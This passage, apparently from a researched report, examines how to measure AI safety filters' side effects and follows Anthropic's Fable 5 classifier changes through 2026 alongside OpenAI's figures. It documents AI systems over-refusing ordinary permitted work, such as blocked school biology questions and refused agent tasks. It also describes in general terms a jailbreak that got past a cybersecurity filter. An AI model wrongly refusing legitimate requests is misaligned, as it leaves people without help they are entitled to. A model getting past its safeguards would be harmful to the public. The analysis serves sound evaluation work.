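|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 system | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points | Added refusals, per conversation |
| 2025 system, wider rules | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1.74% | False positives in Claude.ai traffic |
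| Older design as tested in 2026 | Same four kinds | 0.073% | Queries refused |
| Final 2026 system | Same four kinds | 0.05% | Queries refused |

Measured from the second row, the fall would be 97%, rather than the 87% or 32% given earlier. The 32% is the fairest comparison, since those two systems also cover the same kinds of weapon. But Cunningham and colleagues took each system's rate from its first week on production traffic, and those may have been different weeks with different questions. They could have removed this doubt by running all the designs silently on the same requests.

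The descriptions also became less exact as other people repeated them. Anthropic's summary gives the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", although the paper defines it as a share of all queries. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* calls it a false-positive rate, "down from 0.38%". If almost all flagged queries are harmless, the change in definition hardly affects the 0.05%. But the later version omits that the 0.38 was an increase, had a wide margin of error and came from a filter with narrower rules.

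### Where the computing figures come from

Anthropic estimated the 23.7% increase in computing from prices. The researchers counted the tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) in 1,000 real exchanges and applied Anthropic's price per token for each model. The average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so input made up about 97% of what the classifiers had to read. The overhead could be quite different for a service whose users send short questions and get long answers.

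The final 2026 system needs about 3.5% as much computing as the older design. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to computing "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", although the shadow deployment ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The percentage depends on the model as well as the filter. If a model needed a fifth as much computing as Opus 4.0 and the filter's computing stayed the same, the filter would add about 5%.

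### Comparing random groups of users

A developer who wants to know how a filter changes what people do has to let it act on some users and not on others. If users are assigned at random, the two groups differ only by chance before the filter acts. Comparing flagged users with unflagged ones would be misleading, because they ask about different things.

How many conversations this takes depends mostly on the size of the effect. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give a widely used rule of thumb, n ≈ 16σ²/δ², where n is the number of observations in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and asking for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a refusal, σ² equals p(1 − p), where p is the base rate of refusals, so the rule becomes:

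n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

With a base rate of 1%, p(1 − p) is 0.0099. Detecting a rise of 0.38 points takes 16 × 0.0099/0.0038², or about 11,000 conversations in each group. Detecting a rise of 0.05 points takes 16 × 0.0099/0.0005², or about 630,000. The second rise is 7.6 times smaller but takes about 58 times as many conversations to detect, because δ is squared. A test with 5,000 conversations in each group could reliably detect only a rise of about 0.56 points or more, and would have less than a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.38.

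A large chatbot service can collect 630,000 conversations, but the rule assumes that they are independent, and conversations with the same person tend to be on similar subjects. If each user contributes ten conversations and the correlation between a user's outcomes is 0.1, the developer needs 1.9 times as many, or about 1.2 million per group. Effects on small professions are even harder to measure. If one conversation in 1,000 is about virology, a group of 630,000 includes only 630 such conversations, which is enough to detect a rise of about 1.6 points but not one much smaller.

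Unlike silent deployment, random comparison requires leaving some users without the filter, and an attacker could open new accounts until one landed in the unprotected group. For a filter against biological weapons, a developer could instead compare two settings that both give acceptable protection. That would measure the extra side effects of the stricter setting, but not the side effects of having a filter at all.

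### Showing that a side effect is small enough

To claim that a filter does little harm, a developer needs a non-inferiority test. The developer chooses a margin, the largest harm it would accept, and then has to show that the true harm is below it. An inconclusive result counts against the filter, so a small sample no longer helps the developer.

In setting thresholds for the 2025 classifiers, Anthropic's researchers allowed at most a 0.5-point increase in false positives on WildChat conversations with several turns. The increase on the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations was reported as "not significant", but the test does not show that it was below 0.5 points. The plausible range runs up to 0.59 points if the researchers scored the same conversations twice, and up to 0.8 points if they compared two separate groups.

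*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends combining this test with an ordinary test for deterioration. Both can give a positive result at once. With a margin of one point, the paired reading of Anthropic's data would show that the filter certainly added refusals, but fewer than the margin. Running both tests helps prevent a real, avoidable harm from going unnoticed because the margin is too generous.

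Developers can use the break-even ratio to choose the margin. Suppose a filter stops 95 dangerous requests in 100 million, and its developer thinks stopping each one justifies up to 1,000 wrong refusals. The margin is then 95,000 wrong refusals, or 0.095% of requests. If the filter's true effect is 0.05 percentage points, the test needs about 780,000 requests in each group to distinguish 0.05 from 0.095 at a base rate of 1%.

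### Checking flags by hand

A count of flags doesn't show how many were mistaken, but a developer can estimate this by having experts read a random sample of flagged requests. If they judge 380 of 400 (95%) to be harmless and the filter flags 0.05% of all requests, it wrongly flags about 0.0475% of them. The sampling error on the 95% is only about two percentage points either way.

The same sample measures the benefit much less accurately. In the earlier example, about one flagged request in 527 was dangerous. If reviewers recognise that one but also mistake 2% of the harmless flagged requests for dangerous ones, they will report 11 or 12 dangerous requests instead of one, and the filter's benefit will look more than eleven times as large as it is. Intrusion detectors have the same base-rate problem.

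Companies increasingly use language models for this work, since people can't read millions of conversations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes distort the totals and how to correct them. Let θ be the true share of cases of the kind sought, q₁ the share of those cases that the judge recognises, and q₀ the share of all other cases that it correctly rejects. The expected share that the judge reports is:

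p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose 0.05% of all conversations contain a wrongful refusal, and an AI judge flags 90% of those but also 1% of the rest. It will flag about 1.04% of all conversations, roughly 21 times the true rate. The correction recovers 0.05% if the developer knows that q₀, the share of conversations without a wrongful refusal that the judge correctly leaves unflagged, is exactly 99%. If the developer thinks q₀ is 99.1%, the corrected rate is 0.16%, and at 98.9% it is below zero.

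Lee and colleagues estimate q₀ and q₁ from cases that people have also labelled, and include the uncertainty about both in the confidence interval. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled cases give an interval ten percentage points wide. That may be precise enough to compare two models' accuracy, but not to detect an effect of 0.05 points. When the cases sought are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from q₀, so people should mostly label ordinary cases. A developer can avoid much of the problem by checking only flagged requests, where mistakes are common.

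Correcting for the judge's known error rates doesn't help if the judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle customers' transactions, in which an automated judge reported no defects but people confirmed 23. With p at zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the error rates are. If a dashboard shows no problems, the judge may simply be unable to recognise them.

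### Slower answers

Flag counts also leave out side effects that don't involve a flag, such as delay. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that waited two, nine or 20 seconds before starting each answer. The length of the delay made little difference to how people used the chatbot, but those who waited two seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer. Many participants thought a delay meant the chatbot was deliberating, though long waits sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt its reliability.

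Tabacof (2025), in *Slower Feels Smarter?*, found something similar among real customers. Intercom, which sells a customer-service chatbot called Fin, randomly delayed answers by 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds in a tenth of conversations. Positive feedback rose by up to 0.4 points with the longer delays, and negative feedback didn't increase. Tabacof was surprised enough to run two more experiments, which gave similar results.

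These findings show that satisfaction scores are a poor way to measure the time lost to delays. A person who waits twenty seconds has still lost them, even if they like the answer better, so a safeguard that slows answers down could appear to improve them. When a change makes answers faster, Tabacof recommends adding a third group that gets the change but waits as long as the control group. When a change makes answers slower, as a filter does, Tabacof recommends subtracting the gain that the delay alone would produce. A filter's developer could measure that gain with a third group that gets the same delay but no filter. Comparing this group with the filtered one would isolate the effect of refusals, and comparing it with the ordinary group would isolate the effect of waiting.

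Neither experiment tested the half-second delay that a filter might add. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an extra half second per action made people explore less of a dataset and learn less from it. That task involved many quick actions in a row, so it is more like editing code with an AI assistant than asking a chatbot a question.

### Slightly worse answers

A fallback to a weaker model may give worse answers that aren't obviously bad. Average ratings are nearly useless for detecting this. Suppose users rate answers from one to five with a standard deviation of one, and a filter makes one answer in 2,000 worse by one point. The average falls by 0.0005, and by the same rule of thumb the developer would need 64 million ratings in each group. The developer would learn far more by having both models answer the same few hundred flagged requests and asking experts which answers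 are better.

Ratings also come only from people who choose to give them. In Intercom's experiment, users with longer delays were more likely to answer the satisfaction survey, so the respondents in each group were no longer comparable, even though the company had assigned conversations at random.

An AI judge could rate every answer, but the safeguard may change how often the judge is wrong. For example, the judge might mistake a cautious answer for a refusal more often than a direct one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates can make the worse model look like the better one. A developer should therefore estimate the judge's error rates separately for answers with and without the safeguard.

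### Users who leave or stop asking

Intercom charges its customers for each "resolution". Users confirm some of these by clicking to say that the answer helped. The company assumes the rest when someone receives an answer, leaves no feedback and doesn't ask for a human. Delays raised the overall resolution rate by up to two points, mainly because more people gave up and left. People who have left don't complain, so a chatbot developer who judged a filter by the number of complaints could make the same mistake.

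The developer would need to assign whole users to each group and follow them for weeks. Intercom assigned single conversations instead, so that nobody would get slow service repeatedly. As a result, its experiment couldn't show whether slow answers drove people away permanently. Tabacof cites a Google finding that a half-second delay cut repeat traffic by 20% and that the loss continued after the delay ended.

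Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 5% of users at least once and a tenth of those stop using the service. If 60% of users would otherwise return the next month, the filter lowers that to 59.5%. A developer would need about 150,000 users in each group to detect the change, which a large service could easily manage.

Some people will keep using the chatbot but stop asking about the subjects on which it refused them. A nurse might still use it for letters but take questions about drugs elsewhere. The number of returning users wouldn't change, and the flag rate would fall, as though the filter had become more accurate. To notice this, the developer would have to compare how many medical questions each group asks over time.

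### What companies publish

Anthropic published more about its 2025 filter than about its successor. The earlier paper gives the number of conversations, the error bars and separate results for chemistry. For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues give dates and a percentage for the silent deployment, but they don't report the number of queries or a margin of error, or separate justified flags from mistaken ones. Neither paper measures whether users rephrased their questions or left. OpenAI's over-refusal rates for biology on GPT-6 Astra come from test prompts, so they can't be compared with either of Anthropic's figures.

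Intercom reports the outcomes that the AI developers' papers leave out, including abandoned conversations and feedback, perhaps because it earns money from resolutions. It also checks that each experimental group is the expected size, since a group that is too small can be a sign of faulty random assignment.

*SIRF* (2026) provides the least evidence. It describes a model that rechecks traffic flagged by an older risk filter. The model releases harmless cases equal to about 20% of the older filter's false positives, but the developers withhold the volumes, thresholds and confidence intervals, citing compliance. They acknowledge that the results show only that the system works in production and don't measure the size of its effect.

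Published flag rates would be much more useful if they came with the number of flags and the number of queries. Five flags in 10,000 queries and 500 flags in a million both give a rate of 0.05%. In the first case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.12%, and in the second it is almost certainly between 0.045% and 0.055%.

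## The filters on Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Anthropic changed the filters on its Claude Fable models several times between June and November 2026, and usually published a reason and a figure with each change. This makes Fable the best-documented public example of a developer adjusting safeguards on a system already in use. Most of the figures measure how often the filters interrupted users, and far fewer measure how many dangerous requests the filters caught or missed.

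### The launch on 9 June

In April, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of a more capable class, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. The model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to be released publicly. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with new classifiers that it thought made the release safe. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests they flagged.

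The cybersecurity filter covered writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and other steps in an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. The biology filter was much broader. On earlier models Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and it was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Developers of gene therapies need that ability, but someone designing a dangerous virus would need it too. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In August it said the launch filter had blocked almost all biology queries.

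Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would block some benign requests at first and was working on improvements.

Anthropic said it used the broad filter because it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model, so a student whose biology question fell back to it got roughly the answer they would have got during a delay, while people whose questions didn't trigger the filter got a better one from Fable 5. Compared with a delay, the broad filter made hardly any users worse off, apart from those who lost time when a job switched models halfway through.

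But Anthropic could have launched with a narrower filter instead, and the student did lose something compared with that. A delay would also have protected the public from any attacks that got past the filters.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces both the filter's benefit and its side effects. An attacker whose request the filter catches still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give, so the filter removes only the extra danger Fable 5 poses over the older model. A harmless user whose request is caught loses only the extra quality of Fable 5's answer. In the net-effect formula, H and c are therefore both differences between the two models, and either could be small for a particular request.

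### Too strict or too weak

Much of the anger in launch week was about a hidden safeguard on AI development work, which Anthropic soon made visible, but people also complained about the filters that were visible from the start. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being switched to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

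*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's filter blocked 43 (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
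| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The 36% figure depends on which subjects the testers chose. The filter blocked more school biology questions than virology questions. The testers emphasise this gap, but with 15 questions in each subject, chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten. It is clearer that the filter blocked most questions in or near biology and none of the others, which is roughly what Anthropic had said it would do. A blocked question about giraffes was a false positive in that the question was harmless, but the cause was mainly the breadth of Anthropic's rules rather than the classifier's failure to follow them.

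Other critics worried that the filters were too easy to get past. Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too risky to release to the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if attackers could easily break the safeguards, Fable could also become a national security risk serious enough to justify government intervention.

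Anthropic's evidence at launch was fairly strong. In a reward programme, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the single harmful requests an external partner sent it about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, including some that used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. On a set of hacking tasks, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody in that test tried to evade them. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing.

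### What the 5% counts

The 5% caps only the share of sessions with at least one fallback, whether justified or mistaken. The Hacker News is wrong to conclude that it caps the total disruption, because a session counts once whether it has 20 fallbacks or a single one that spoils a whole day's work.

A session can be a single question about a recipe or a programming job that takes the model hours. Longer jobs give the filters more chances to trigger. Suppose each step has a one-in-1,000 chance of a fallback, independently of the others. A chat with three steps then has a 0.3% chance of at least one fallback, and a job with 500 steps has a 39% chance. If there are nine such chats for every job, about 4% of all sessions have a fallback. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report a figure below 5% even if fallbacks interrupted 39% of long jobs.

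Independent tests of Fable 5 had higher fallback rates. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, most of them on science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The index combines ten tests rather than sampling what people ask, so the 8% is consistent with Anthropic's 5%. It shows how quickly the rate rises when a set of tasks contains more science.

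On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long automated tasks, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, often switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. This gap of about five points doesn't isolate the effect of the fallback, because the diverted tasks involved more science and may have been harder to begin with. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks, so the 35% figure probably covers a different set of tasks or counts refusals differently.

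Another testing company, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 both with fallbacks allowed and with every refusal counted as a failure. The filters' side effects barely showed on the company's main index, where counting refusals as failures lowered the score by 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

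That drop of about 38 points comes from questions that the filter flagged and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the filter must have flagged at least 38% of the test. The score with fallbacks was still 93%, so users who asked similar questions would have lost little when Opus 4.8 answered instead. Users without fallbacks would have lost a great deal, because their flagged requests get no answer.

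A refusal can do more damage in automated work. In the exam-question test, which ran Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, blocks appeared as errors instead of fallbacks. The testers warn that when one AI system directs several others, one such error can stop the whole job.

### The withdrawal and the July classifier

Researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity filter within days of the launch. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone.

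Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass posed little danger. In the company's tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass didn't help attackers do anything they couldn't already do with other models.

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

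The 99% figure covers only attempts that use one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would perform against a new one. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false positives, so readers can't work out how many extra programmers the classifier interrupted for each attempt it stopped. If every other model could do what the technique made Fable 5 do, stopping the technique prevented very little harm, however reliably the classifier did it.

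The classifier may still have been worthwhile because it helped to bring the model back. The withdrawal lasted 19 days and affected every Fable 5 user. With steady traffic and fallbacks in 5% of sessions, the filters would take 380 days to move as many sessions to an older model as the withdrawal affected. A developer that expects a government to withdraw a model after a minor bypass has good reason to accept many more false positives than the harm from the bypass alone would justify. In that case, the extra strictness helps users mainly by keeping the model available, and it adds only slight protection from attackers.

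The cyber classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as asking for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as asking for a vulnerability search, which could serve either attack or defence. Like the biology filter, they have a safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wide margin catches more harmful requests and also limits the damage from many jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that Anthropic blocked out of caution. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was of this minor kind. The margin's false positives therefore serve a purpose that isn't reflected in a simple count of them. But the margin can't help much if outsiders treat every breach of it as a serious failure, as the government arguably did in June.

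To reduce that risk, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed to score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. The Amazon researchers' technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests of the other models were right. A shared scale could help developers roughly estimate H for different failures instead of treating them all as equally bad.

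### The August update in biology

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. By then, flagged biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users had complained for weeks about harmless requests setting off the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session mid-task, and that the overblocking had become a running joke.

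The update let through far more questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and allowed Fable 5 to help health professionals with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% across its products.

However, users experience fallbacks on every subject, and the total fell by much less. Anthropic said in a footnote that total fallbacks fell by about 67% on Claude.ai, its chatbot, and 55% on Cowork, its assistant for office work. They fell by only 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the developer platform, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software.

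These figures give an estimate of biology's share of each product's fallbacks before the update. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% and the others stayed the same, the percentage fall in total fallbacks equals 0.85 times biology's original share. On Claude.ai, the total fell by 67%, so biology's share would have been about 79% (67% ÷ 0.85).

| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Fallbacks left, per 100 before | Biology's share after |
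|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 33 | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 45 | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 83 | 4% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% | 93 | 1% |

Nearly four in five fallbacks on Claude.ai had come from biology, so the update removed most of them. On the developer platform, fewer than one in ten had come from biology, so customers there would hardly have noticed the change. The rest presumably came mostly from the cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic had tightened in July, interfering with routine coding. Someone who read only the headline figure of 85% would have expected a similar improvement everywhere.

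The estimates assume that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on each product, which may not be true. Biology requests on the developer platform may come largely from research companies, whose work the filter still blocks. If biology fallbacks there fell by only 35%, they must have made up 20% of the total before the update instead of 8%. The Claude.ai estimate can vary less. Biology fallbacks there must have fallen by at least 67%, even if they made up all of the fallbacks before the update, and they must have made up at least 67% of the total, even if the update removed every one of them.

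In September, Anthropic described the 85% more narrowly, saying that the biology safeguards fired 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the figure covers only those requests, the shares in the table do too, and research questions that still fell back would add to biology's total.

None of these percentages shows how many people were affected, because that depends on how common fallbacks were on each product before the update. The 5% figure from June doesn't give those rates, because it was an average over all products and Anthropic had since changed the filters.

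Anthropic gave no matching figure for missed dangerous requests. It said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could be used for good or harm. If one missed dangerous request is as bad as 100,000 needless fallbacks, the update was worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 100,000 of the newly allowed requests was dangerous. The published figures don't show whether the update met that threshold, though Anthropic may have data that would.

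The requests that the update allows still suggest that it was a good trade. Someone asking what a high cholesterol reading means is very unlikely to be building a weapon, and Opus 5 could probably answer the question anyway. Anthropic's main concern was skilled people who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and the filter still blocks ordinary research in the riskiest fields. An attacker would now have to disguise a complicated laboratory task as a patient's question or homework, which would be harder. Professional biologists gained least, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was still not usable for them.

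### A narrower cybersecurity filter in September

The next change helped programmers. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and the company's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". It also reports that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from them. These measures differ because interventions include justified ones as well as false positives. If the filter had made 100 interventions, 80 of them mistaken, a 60% fall in mistakes would remove 48, while a 60% fall in interventions would remove 60.

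Part of the fall also came from a rule change. In July, Anthropic considered searching for vulnerabilities ambiguous and blocked it on purpose. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for them in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but still not to write exploits. This change reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders. If 30 of every 100 interventions had been for such searches, the new rule alone would account for half of the 60% fall.

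Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the version of a program that a computer runs, because attackers often have only the binary, while defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for such searches. The rule lets a filter judge a request partly by what the user has, which is harder to fake than a claim to be a defender. However, anyone can download the source code of much important software.

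Anthropic published more about missed requests this time than it had for biology. In the system card, it reports that the new classifiers caught practically all the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's did.

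These results are better evidence that the change was an improvement, because they cover both kinds of mistake. But they come from different sets of requests, one of harmful examples and one of live traffic, so they don't show how many harmless sessions were blocked for each attack stopped. The language model used to pick out defensive sessions may also have misclassified some attackers as defenders.

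The August and September figures together give a rough estimate of how much fallbacks fell for Claude Code users. Of every 100 fallbacks before August, about 83 remained after the biology update, three of them from biology. If the other 80 all came from the cybersecurity filter and fell by 60%, 32 would remain, for a total of 35 and a combined fall of about 65%. The fall would be smaller if some of the 80 came from other filters, such as the one against distillation.

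Fable 5.1's safeguards still interrupted some harmless work, and Anthropic attributes a few points of the model's deficit on a test of long technical jobs to them. The company kept a wider safety margin than on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. Flagged cybersecurity requests continued to go to Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did.

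Anthropic relied increasingly on exemptions for professionals. Vetted life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, and Anthropic planned to offer the same to vetted security workers. Exemptions help the people a filter affects most without loosening it for anyone else. But people have to apply for them, and at first only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Students and independent researchers may have equally harmless purposes but no institution to vouch for them.

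### OpenAI's safeguards for security work

OpenAI faced the same problem in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company planned to limit the model's most advanced security features to a small group of testers, and that it warned its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse.

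OpenAI's figures are about attacks. In tests with jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement came from the model's training, which cut the share of requests it failed to refuse by nearly four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring may stop some of the remaining requests.

OpenAI's 91.5% is a share of deliberate attacks in a test, while Anthropic's 5% is a share of ordinary sessions, so the two figures can't be compared. To compare the two companies' side effects, a customer would need the share of harmless security requests that each one refuses or sends to a weaker model, measured on similar traffic.

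The companies also differ in how they vary their filters between users. Anthropic starts with a strict filter for the public and loosens it for people it has vetted. OpenAI also reserves some abilities for selected testers, but it refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher-risk. If the ratings are at least somewhat accurate, dangerous requests are more common among those accounts, so each extra refusal is more likely to stop one. Most users never face the stricter setting, but someone wrongly rated as higher-risk will face it repeatedly. Security researchers whose normal work looks like hacking are more likely than most people to be wrongly rated.

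### From a broad filter to a pause

On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable keeps its strong protections in cybersecurity and biology, and that the company has expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply to use Mythos.

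Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on slowing the development of the most capable AI systems. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei says that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches.

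The release pause, which concerns filters on users' requests, is a separate decision from the six-week delay in Johnson's headline. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay applies to the training of Anthropic's next model and is mainly meant to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and to improve its alignment.

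In June, Anthropic chose a broad filter over a delay, but in November it chose a delay. The side effects alone can't explain the change. Anthropic could have released the next model with an even broader filter and sent flagged requests to Fable 5.2. Few users would have been worse off than under a pause, for the same reason that few were worse off in June. A pause makes more sense if Anthropic doubted that its classifiers would catch enough of the dangerous requests, even with a very wide safety margin. Each missed request matters more when a model can do more harm, so a miss rate that was acceptable for Fable 5 may be too high for its successors.

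Critics who thought the June launch too risky could argue that Anthropic should have applied this reasoning then. But its filters had held up well in months of testing, and the one bypass that led to the withdrawal seems to have given attackers nothing new. Critics who thought the filters too strict have less reason to welcome the pause, since it keeps the new models from everyone, including the great majority whose requests would never have set off a filter. How much those users lose depends on how much better the new models are and how long the pause lasts. This loss won't appear in any fallback rate, because users aren't told when a better model would have answered their question.

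## Filters for users in crisis, for minors and for illegal content

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of Fable's users want to build a weapon, and there may be hardly any. Other safeguards are meant to detect users who are thinking about suicide, children who are using a service as adults, and images of child sexual abuse. These make up a tiny share of all users or files but still number in the thousands or millions, so the benefit of detecting them is easier to estimate. The consequences of a mistake range from an unneeded helpline number to a police investigation.

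### A million users a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some people belong to more than one group.

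A January 2026 news report on LexisNexis put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. Based on that figure, about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the shares of users showing these signs stayed the same as the service passed a billion users in 2026, the numbers rose to at least 1.5 million and 700,000.

Small errors can greatly change these estimates because the groups are such small shares of the total. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the users who weren't suicidal, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would have been flagged by mistake. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. It says that to find a useful share of the people at risk, "we have to tolerate some false positives", but it doesn't give a false positive rate.

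### What the 65% to 80% cut measures

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to teach the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people towards professional help. The company estimates that answers falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common. It also tested the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject it tested, and asked clinicians to compare some answers with those of an older model, GPT-4o.

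| Fall in unwanted answers | Real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Difficult test conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The 65% to 80% reduction therefore describes real conversations, which makes it more useful than a test result. But OpenAI doesn't say how common unwanted answers were in real traffic before the update. If one in ten of the 1.2 million users with suicidal signs had been getting a poor answer each week, a 65% cut would spare 78,000 of them, compared with 7,800 if it had been one in 100. The test results can't be used to estimate the earlier rate, because OpenAI chose test conversations in which models were likely to fail.

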